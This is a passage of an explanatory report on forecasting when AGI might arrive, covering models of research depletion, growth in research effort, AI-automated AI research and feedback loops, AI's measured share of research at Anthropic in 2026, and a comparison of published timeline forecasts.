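
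It is less certain whether the same ability extends to AI research. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything that can be tested, including improvements to AI. Understanding AI takes seriously the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

A mathematical problem has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proposed proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures cheaply. Physics and biology ultimately depend on experiments. AI research is in between, because its experiments run on computers but the important ones can be very expensive.

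Easy checking doesn't seem to be enough by itself to accelerate progress. The speed of a training program and the strength of a chess engine are easy to measure, yet METR found no clear acceleration in either by August. METR suggests several possible reasons, including differences in how much people spend on AI searches, how well the models suit each field and how much companies disclose. The matrix-multiplication exponent was in the same group of flat series before it jumped, so the others could jump too, though not necessarily all by a factor of 70.

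The missing ideas for AGI are also harder to check than a faster training program. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as solving continual learning, and a promising result on a small model may not hold for a large one. Small experiments can also fail to reveal a good idea. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so an AI system that judged designs by small experiments would have seen only a small part of that advantage.

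## Growing research effort and AI researchers

If research effort keeps growing, as it did in mathematics in 2026, a forecaster can measure time in units of that effort instead of years. Davidson did this with researcher-years and computation.

### Effort in place of years

As with drug approvals, growth in research effort (g) can cancel depletion (δ) and keep the discovery rate constant from year to year.

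On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander justifies using Lindy's law by arguing that fields usually gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant even as the easy discoveries run out. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly add to their number, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

The method for a falling discovery rate also works for a rising one. Let n be g − δ, so that the discovery rate after t years is λe^(nt). Measured in years at today's discovery rate, the past T years and the next t years come to

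T* = (1 − e^(−nT))/n and t* = (e^(nt) − 1)/n.

For Alexander's landmarks since 2010, a = 4 and T = 16. If n is 0.05, the past 16 years count as only 11.0, because research effort was lower then, and the next ten count as 13.0. The chance of another breakthrough within ten years is 1 − (1 + 13.0/11.0)^(−4), or 96%.

| g − δ | At least one in five years | At least one in ten years | At least three in ten years |
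|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 49% | 67% | 16% |
| 0 | 66% | 86% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 96% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 99% | 92% |

Growth in effort, like depletion, matters most to people who think that several breakthroughs are missing.

A forecaster shouldn't extend a positive n far into the future, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. In the model that Bloom and colleagues suggest, research gets harder as technology advances, so δ rises with the pace of discovery. Suppose effort growth and depletion have both been 4% a year, and effort growth then increases to 9%. The discovery rate at first rises by 5% a year, but depletion gradually rises to match effort growth, and the discovery rate levels off at 2.25 times its old value. After ten years it is 1.5 times the old value, close to the 1.6 that a constant n of 0.05 would give. After thirty years it is 2.1 times the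 old value, compared with 4.5 under a constant n.

The same model gives Alexander's rule some theoretical support. As long as effort grows at a steady rate, δ moves towards g, so we should expect a roughly constant discovery rate in an established field. AI research is not in that position, because its effort has been growing unusually fast.

### Duplicated work

Twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries only if they try different things. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. On average, ten teams will try about 9.6 different ideas, 100 teams about 63, and 1,000 teams nearly all 100. The first tenfold increase in teams multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6.

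Duplication of research is worst when there are more teams than promising ideas. Secrecy makes it worse, since companies that hide their results can't avoid repeating each other's failures. A sudden increase in effort also makes it worse, because many people then start from the same state of knowledge. Copies of a single AI model may be especially prone to duplication if they tend to have the same ideas.

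The usual correction for duplication, which raises the number of researchers to a power p below 1, lowers the growth rate of useful effort from g to pg. If g is 0.09 and δ is 0.04, the chance of another of Alexander's landmarks within ten years is 96% without duplication. It falls to 92% if p is 3/4, the value Bloom and colleagues use, and to 87% if p is 1/2.

The exponent p matters far more when the number of researchers jumps suddenly. If AI multiplied that number by a thousand overnight, useful effort would rise 178-fold with an exponent of 3/4 but only 32-fold with an exponent of 1/2. Nobody has measured p for a jump this large, because no field has had one.

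### The apple-picking model

AI agents may also be unable to make some discoveries, however many agents a company runs. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple but are slow and expensive, while agents are fast and cheap but can reach only the low apples. The model defines a low apple as any improvement that an agent can find, so it doesn't predict which improvements those will be.

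Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

q e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

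For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per million dollars).

| Spending | Apples left, agents alone | Apples left, people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 75% | 90% |
| $2 million | 65% | 82% |
| $5 million | 60% | 61% |
| $10 million | 60% | 37% |
| $20 million | 60% | 14% |

The agents make quick progress and then stop, and people overtake them at about $5 million. Cunningham and Shetty propose measuring an agent's ability by this crossing point, the amount of human work at which people and agents with equal budgets make equal progress.

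A sensible manager in this example would spend the first $1.8 million on agents. By then the agents have picked a third of the apples, and another dollar spent on people would achieve as much as another dollar spent on agents. All further money should go to people, who pick about 10% of the remaining apples per million dollars. People alone would have needed $4.1 million to pick the first third, so the agents give the field a head start but don't change its later rate of progress.

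Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of agents to bring such a jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. In most other models of AI-assisted research, better AI either makes people more productive or replaces them, and progress stays faster. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because companies release new models often and partly because human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

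The evidence comes from problems that people had already worked on heavily. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them ground-breaking. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two changes credited to AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the competition, saved 21%.

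Cunningham and Shetty estimate the agents' ability in March 2026 only loosely, as equal to about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Under either estimate, running the same agent a second time adds little, because the first run has already made most of the improvements the agent can find. The estimate also depends on the starting point, since an agent will achieve much less on a program that other agents have already improved.

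If AI agents can't help with breakthroughs, they hardly affect when breakthroughs arrive, except by freeing money and time for human researchers. Suppose instead that they can help, that each generation of agents saves a month of work on every problem, and that companies release three generations a year. Researchers would then get 12.5 years' worth of work done in ten years, and the chance of another of Alexander's landmarks in that time would rise from 86% to 90%.

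The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that agents' reach stays at a month. Earlier in 2026, Tao said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's problems, that about six hundred were still open, and that a big advance in AI models might solve a few more. The advances that followed produced results on much harder problems, up to and including the Riemann hypothesis. These results came in bursts, as the forecasting model predicts, but a burst can be large enough to include breakthroughs.

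As its authors acknowledge, the model also assumes that nobody can direct the search towards promising branches, ignores the computing power that experiments need, and covers only the work that agents do alone, not the help they give to people.

### When discoveries improve the researchers

In AI research, unlike most fields, a discovery can make the next generation of researchers better. Cunningham and Shetty add this to their model by letting the robot eat the apples and grow. The robot can keep growing without human help if the number of new apples each centimetre of height brings within reach, multiplied by the centimetres gained per apple, exceeds 1. If each extra centimetre brings five apples into reach and each apple adds a quarter of a centimetre, one centimetre of growth leads to another 1.25, and growth accelerates. If each apple adds only 0.15 centimetres, one centimetre leads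 to 0.75, then 0.56, and the robot stops after growing four centimetres in all. The condition can hold at one height and fail at another where apples are sparser.

Forethought derives a similar condition for AI systems that can do all AI research and run on a fixed stock of computers. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two researchers. Whether the second doubling comes faster than the first depends on how much harder it is.

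| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. In the bottom row, the doubling times add up to eight months, so the model predicts infinite progress by then. In reality, physical limits would eventually slow progress.

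Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. In the growth model of Bloom and colleagues, r is 1/β, so progress speeds up if β is below 1.

The best estimate of r that Forethought cites is 1.4, for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the entire infinite series takes less than six months. At 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures suggest that r is probably above 1, but the range for image recognition extends below 1.

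The estimates are also based on human researchers, whose numbers grew gradually. They already reflect the ordinary duplication of work among those researchers, but millions of copies of one model might duplicate far more. Computing power is another obstacle, since it limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could get around both problems.

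Even if r is below 1, full automation could begin with a burst of progress. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. But full automation might instead begin slowly. Forethought calculates that ten million of the first capable systems would do the work of only a few thousand people if each system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought.

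None of this directly gives a rate of breakthroughs, because the estimates of r measure efficiency, and greater efficiency may not be enough to produce a breakthrough like continual learning.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Forethought's condition applies once AI systems do all of the research. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how close AI systems are to that point. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About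 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic drew the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. There is no standard method for such measurements, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of relying on AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The growth since February is too large for moderate errors to explain, but the 26% figure could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

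If the 26% of the work done by AI took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the whole process. At Anthropic that step is already human code review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The calculation also assumes that the company still does the same mix of work, but a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that AI changes which work a company chooses to do. Engineers may now run many experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, which add to AI's share of the work but may contribute little to progress.

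Estimated gains in speed are smaller than the share of AI-written code might suggest. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The METR estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts was about twice the historical speed.

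Part of the disagreement is over how much speeding up labour accelerates research that also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if people worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's view implied that they would have to work roughly forty times as fast. If the rate of progress rises as a power of labour speed, working four times as fast makes progress 1.8 times as fast on the first view and 1.3 times as fast on the second.

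Other evidence suggests that much recent progress came from sources other than AI-led research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, nearly two years before Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The newest models also cannot yet fully replace staff. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

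If AI has doubled the rate at which researchers make breakthroughs, and the rate stays there, the next ten years count as twenty at the old rate. The chance of another of Alexander's landmarks is then 96%, and the chance of at least three is 75%. Steady growth of 5% a year gives almost the same figures. However, the measurements cover all of a company's research, most of which is not a search for breakthroughs.

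### When spending stops growing

Research effort can't keep growing fast indefinitely, so a forecaster who includes this growth must also include its end. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in one quarter. This makes it less likely that the companies will soon run out of money for research. But if OpenAI's annual revenue rate kept tripling each year, it would pass $3 trillion in 2030 and reach nearly $10 trillion in 2031, so growth at this pace will have to end within a few years.

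A slowdown could also be deliberate. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026 but disagreed about how to achieve it, and that President Trump rejected new rules.

How much the discovery rate would fall depends on how fast effort had been growing. Suppose that each 1% increase in total effort to date has the same chance of producing a breakthrough, as in Davidson's trials. If total effort has been growing at a rate g and effort per year then levels off, the discovery rate t years later is

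initial rate / (1 + gt).

The table shows how much of the rate remains if effort grew by 11% a year, as AI publications did, or 3.55-fold a year, which is one estimate of the recent growth in computing power used by the largest AI systems.

| Years since effort levelled off | Growth had been 11% a year | Growth had been 3.55-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 44% |
| 3 | 76% | 21% |
| 5 | 66% | 14% |
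| 10 | 49% | 7% |

In the right-hand column, the rate falls by more than half within a year, even though researchers are working as hard as ever, because each further 1% takes them longer than the last.

### The exchange between Demski and Benson-Tilsen

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski disagreed about such a fall. Demski estimated a 50% to 60% chance that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen noticed that Demski's yearly chance seemed to drop steeply after that date, and asked why it wasn't more like drawing from an urn with a 10% chance of success every year.

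Suppose success has not come by 2030. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of success in the following five years is 41%. If the yearly chance has fallen to 2%, the five-year chance is 10%.

Demski gave two reasons for the drop. Companies could not keep multiplying their spending on computing power beyond about 2030, and might struggle to do so after 2028. If superhuman AI had not arrived by then, that would also be evidence that deep learning was the wrong approach.

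Benson-Tilsen replied, "Why no smear?" He saw no reason why AI should need either one more large increase in computing power or several more decades. It might need a little, a moderate amount, or a lot more work on the algorithms. He argued that resources can take longer than expected to have an effect, and that a new insight can lead to others. He accepted that the yearly chance of achieving AI could decline as funding stopped growing, but not that it could decline sharply.

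Demski answered that the sharp part of the fall came from a loss of money and talent, while his doubts about deep learning would grow more gradually. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks deep learning is equally likely to be the right approach or the wrong one, with a yearly chance of success of 20% if it is right and 1% if it is wrong. Five years of failure lower the estimated yearly chance from 10.5% to 5.9%, or about one percentage point a year, so a sharp fall has to come from spending.

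As the table above shows, a levelling-off in computing power can cause a sharp drop in the discovery rate. But nobody knows when the levelling-off will happen, and this uncertainty smears the expected drop over several years, much as Benson-Tilsen wanted. Suppose it is equally likely to come at the end of any year from 2027 to 2032. The average discovery rate, as estimated today, is then 66% of its present level at the end of 2030 and 22% at the end of 2033, and it never drops by more than 15 percentage points in a year. Forecasters should therefore expect a gradual decline for now, but be ready to cut their estimate sharply once spending stops growing.

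Demski's case for a fall has another weakness. He gave at most a 10% chance that larger training runs alone would produce superhuman AI by 2030. Most of his probability therefore depended on new ideas, which researchers would keep having after spending levelled off.

The two also disagreed about why AI had improved so fast. Demski compared progress to water rising behind a dam, already several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen replied that a dam further upstream had just opened fully, meaning that AI companies had gained a great deal by training on human writing but could do so only once. Demski thought this gain would set off another surge of progress, because AI systems that had absorbed all published research could combine its ideas and test them quickly. He asked what would happen if a professor's vision, which now takes generations of students thirty years to build, took a few weeks.

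Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would help much with the ideas that matter. He argued that most researchers never have one, and that ten times as much free time doesn't produce ten times as many. He thought automation was unlikely to speed up the relevant research by much more than a factor of two. Demski pointed out that fields differ, and that AI researchers can try things and see whether they work. By the end he had lowered his estimate to about 30%, partly because companies had found a major new training method only about once every two years.

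How far the discovery rate could fall also depends on which side of the dispute over ideas is right. If breakthroughs depend on rare people thinking for a long time, the recent growth in spending has barely raised the rate, so the rate will fall little when that growth ends. If money and computing power have raised the rate a great deal, much of that gain could disappear when they stop growing, unless AI researchers are by then good enough to make up for the loss.

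## The forecasts side by side

The table below gives each model's forecast from the end of 2026. The first two rows treat AGI as a single event that has not happened in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop. The other rows base their discovery rate on Alexander's four landmarks since 2010 and give the chance that researchers have found every missing idea. In the last two rows, the discovery rate falls or rises by 5% a year.

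| Model | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2036 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as one event, time-invariant Laplace rule | 1.4% | 12.5% | 70 years |
| AGI as one event, first-trial probability of 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| One breakthrough missing, constant rate | 22% | 86% | 3.0 years |
| Two missing, constant rate | 3% | 64% | 7.3 years |
| Three missing, constant rate | 0.4% | 42% | 11.7 years |
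| One missing, depletion outruns effort | 14% | 67% | 5.3 years |
| One missing, effort outruns depletion | 30% | 96% | 2.0 years |

The top two rows are so much lower because they ignore partial progress. They treat AGI as a single event, so 2017 counts only as another year without AGI, even though the transformer was introduced that year. Forecasts that count landmarks include the transformer as a step towards AGI. At the constant rate, the chance of finding every missing landmark by 2036 is 15% if five are missing, 8% if six are and 2% if eight are. The Laplace figure of 12.5% is therefore about what the constant rate gives if five or six landmarks are missing, and Davidson's first-trial probability corresponds to about eight.

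### What drives the spread

The forecasts depend most on which events are counted and how many breakthroughs are still needed. Under the same formula and prior, if three breakthroughs are missing and the forecaster counts all six of Alexander's landmarks since 1950, the chance of getting them by 2036 is 6%. If only one is missing and the forecaster uses the rate since 2010, the chance is 86%.

The trend in the discovery rate has the next largest effect, moving the forecast for one missing breakthrough between 67% and 96%. The choice of prior matters less, as long as there is a record to work from. Dropping the virtual success lowers the forecast from 86% to 77% for one missing breakthrough and from 42% to 29% for three.

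This ranking has two exceptions. If three breakthroughs are missing, the forecast ranges from 16% to 73% depending on the trend, which is a larger difference than that between needing one breakthrough and needing three. If AGI is a single event that has never happened, the forecast ranges from 2.6% to 12.5% depending only on the prior.

Short-term forecasts are even more sensitive to the number of missing ideas. Needing two breakthroughs instead of one cuts the chance for 2027 from 22% to 3%. People who think AGI will probably arrive in 2027 must therefore believe that existing methods are enough, or that discovery is now far faster than the landmarks suggest.

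### From the last breakthrough to transformative AI

Most rows give a date for an idea, and ideas take time to change an economy. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), warns that people discussing AI timelines often mean different things. Some mean when a system will have certain capabilities, others when it will affect the physical world, and others when people will lose the ability to change the outcome.

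The transformer is the best recent case for estimating the lag. ChatGPT came five years after it. Almost four years after that, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effect on GDP or employment, and only 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025. The lag between the transformer and a transformed economy is therefore already more than nine years. For electricity in American manufacturing, the second stage alone, from usable technology to large economic effect, took two to four decades.

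AGI could spread faster than either, because it could do some of the work of deployment itself. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland's model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated coding. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's ability to automate chip production and the wider economy.

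The same post also dates the economic effect directly, by extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI companies. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion, or most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. At the same growth rate, that moves the date to mid-2031. Even if growth doesn't slow, which would be unprecedented for a technology sector, the transformation is more than four years away on this measure.

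The lag between the last breakthrough and transformative AI could reasonably be anywhere from two to thirty years, with five to ten the most likely. If one breakthrough is missing, a lag of two years lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 86% to 80%, and a lag of five years lowers it to 66%. A lag of ten years lowers it to zero, because the breakthrough would have to come today. Giving these three lags equal weight lowers the forecast to 49%. Over the next ten years, the lag is therefore a bigger source of doubt about transformative AI than depletion is.

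### Combining breakthroughs with existing trends

None of the models in the table covers the possibility that existing methods will reach AGI without a new idea. A forecaster can include it by giving that view a weight w and its own distribution of dates:

P(AGI by year t) = w × P(existing methods get there by t) + (1 − w) × P(the missing breakthroughs and a system that uses them arrive by t).

For example, suppose that if existing methods suffice, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2030 and 95% by the end of 2036. If they don't, suppose that one, two or three breakthroughs are missing, each number equally likely, and that developers need another year after the last breakthrough to train a system that uses it. That year is much shorter than the lag above because it covers only the time needed to produce a capable system.

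| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods suffice | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Breakthroughs needed | 0% | 24% | 60% |
| Mixture, w = 0.2 | 10% | 35% | 67% |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 25% | 52% | 77% |
| Mixture, w = 0.8 | 40% | 69% | 88% |

The forecast for 2027 is half of w, so people who disagree about that year are disagreeing about whether existing methods suffice. For 2036, moving w from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the forecast by only 21 percentage points, because AGI is more likely than not by then even under the breakthrough model.

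The weight w should change as time passes. If w is 0.5 now and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, Bayes' rule lowers w to one third, and another three years without AGI lower it to 21%. The forecaster would then give AGI a 53% chance of arriving in the following six years. A view that names an early date loses weight quickly when the date passes, while the breakthrough model loses very little because it gave AGI only a small chance of arriving that year.

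The mixture's main weakness is that it treats the two views as separate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that they are linked. He regards continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible gaps in current systems. But he thinks scaled-up versions of those systems might automate nearly all AI research without closing either gap, for example by learning from every deployed agent and retraining often. The automated researchers would find the missing ideas soon afterwards.

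A forecaster can represent a mild version of this argument by letting AI double the discovery rate from the start of 2028. The chance of AGI by 2036 in the second row then rises from 60% to 82%, and the chance under the even mixture rises from 77% to 88%. Kokotajlo expects a much larger speed-up. His argument depends on AI being good at finding new ideas as well as carrying out known ones, which sceptics dispute.

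### Forecasts in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. They reach an earlier milestone, an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, by several methods:

| Method | Date for the AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
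| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up in research for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and the group says METR's report on the company influenced it more than any other source. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled is also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical speed. The full model is sensitive to details. It gives a later date if its runs must also match an estimate for May 2026, because the speed-up must then have grown more slowly.

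Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the key data to protect its research from competitors. One of Anthropic's co-founders agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

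Mowshowitz thinks that forecasters were right to shorten their timelines but that some have overreacted. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can do doubled about every four months, as it has recently on benchmarks, AI would reach the current benchmark estimate in about 20 months. If it doubled once a year, that would take about five years. The sceptical case therefore depends much more on Naam's evidence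 of slow growth than on the size of the gap, and that evidence so far covers less than a year.

Few of these forecasts explicitly allow for a breakthrough that nobody can predict. The methods in the table extend trends or model how automation feeds back into research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo raised as an open question whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend. He allowed for unknown obstacles by adjusting his result by intuition, which left a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050. The even mixture, which gives a 50% chance that breakthroughs are needed, produces a similar figure of about 5%, assuming that existing methods will have succeeded by then if they suffice.

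Hassabis has said that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, but he expects them within a few years. Mowshowitz allows for breakthroughs more loosely, by advising people to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving.

Forecasts based on trends and judgement can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' past median dates for AGI. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then later again to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 that November. It was still 2035 in January 2026, but the group's new range implies that it is now about six or seven years earlier.

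Under the Laplace rule, the ten-year forecast would have fallen over the past year from 12.7% to 12.5%. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in 2026, so its stability is not evidence of accuracy. But a forecaster whose median can move by six years in less than a year should give a wide range of dates, and a model of breakthroughs is one way to decide how wide that range should be.

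### How the forecasts of 2021 and 2023 have fared

In a report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The table shows the relative weight Epoch AI's staff gave this model and four others in 2023, along with each model's probability of transformative AI or AGI by three dates.

| Model | Share of trust | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: when developers can afford as much computation as the brain or evolution used | 50% | 8% | 47% | 78% |
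| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 28% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions: how often the world economy has moved to a much faster kind of growth | 16% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| The Median Group's list of insights | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation: when a computer could simulate a human brain in detail | 3% | 1% | 25% | 88% |

Epoch AI's combined forecast was 8% by 2030 and 27% by 2050, with a median of 2089. The 2030 column averages about 6% rather than 8%, perhaps because Epoch AI fitted curves to the forecasts before combining them. Forecasts that relied on people's judgement were much earlier, with 25% by 2030 and a median of 2045.

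The models that rely on historical frequencies have very long tails. Epoch AI suggests that these tails represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, while the biological anchors extrapolate inputs that researchers already understand. The staff's weights were therefore split almost evenly between the two approaches, with 53% on the models based on known inputs and 47% on the rest. These weights are close to the even mixture above, but the combined forecast was far lower because both groups of models gave later dates than their counterparts do today.

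Since then, AI has progressed faster than almost all of these forecasts implied. Davidson later built a second model, which uses the biological anchors and includes automated research. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating it for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Todd compared a range of forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem comparable to a Millennium problem in about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem, in September 2026.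 Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

This is good evidence against the low weight that many people gave to rapid progress. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's prior, which deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. Forecasters have far more evidence about those capabilities in 2026 than they had in 2021, so it would be a mistake to quote his 8% as a current forecast, but no test has shown his method to be wrong.

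The absence of AGI so far is only weak evidence about which prior is better. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implied a 98% chance that AGI would not arrive between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, and the time-invariant Laplace rule implied a 91% chance. An observer who gave the two priors equal weight at the end of 2020 would have raised the weight on the first from 50% to 52% after those six years without AGI.

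An early arrival would be more informative. If AGI arrives in 2027, the Laplace rule will have assigned that outcome about five times the probability the lower prior did, and a trend-based forecast of 50% will have assigned it about 185 times the lower prior's probability. But events forecast at 8% should happen about once in every twelve or thirteen cases, so an early arrival would not prove that Davidson's reasoning in 2021 was bad. He might have lacked evidence that became available later.

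To judge the priors themselves, forecasters would need many similar cases, and AGI is only one. Suppose they applied the two methods to other technologies that had gone 70 years without success, then waited ten years to see whether each succeeded. If one method was right, they would need about 30 to 50 independent technologies before they could expect the evidence to favour it by twenty to one. Davidson suggests testing his method on the technologies that people in 1920 hoped for, which could supply a sample of that size.
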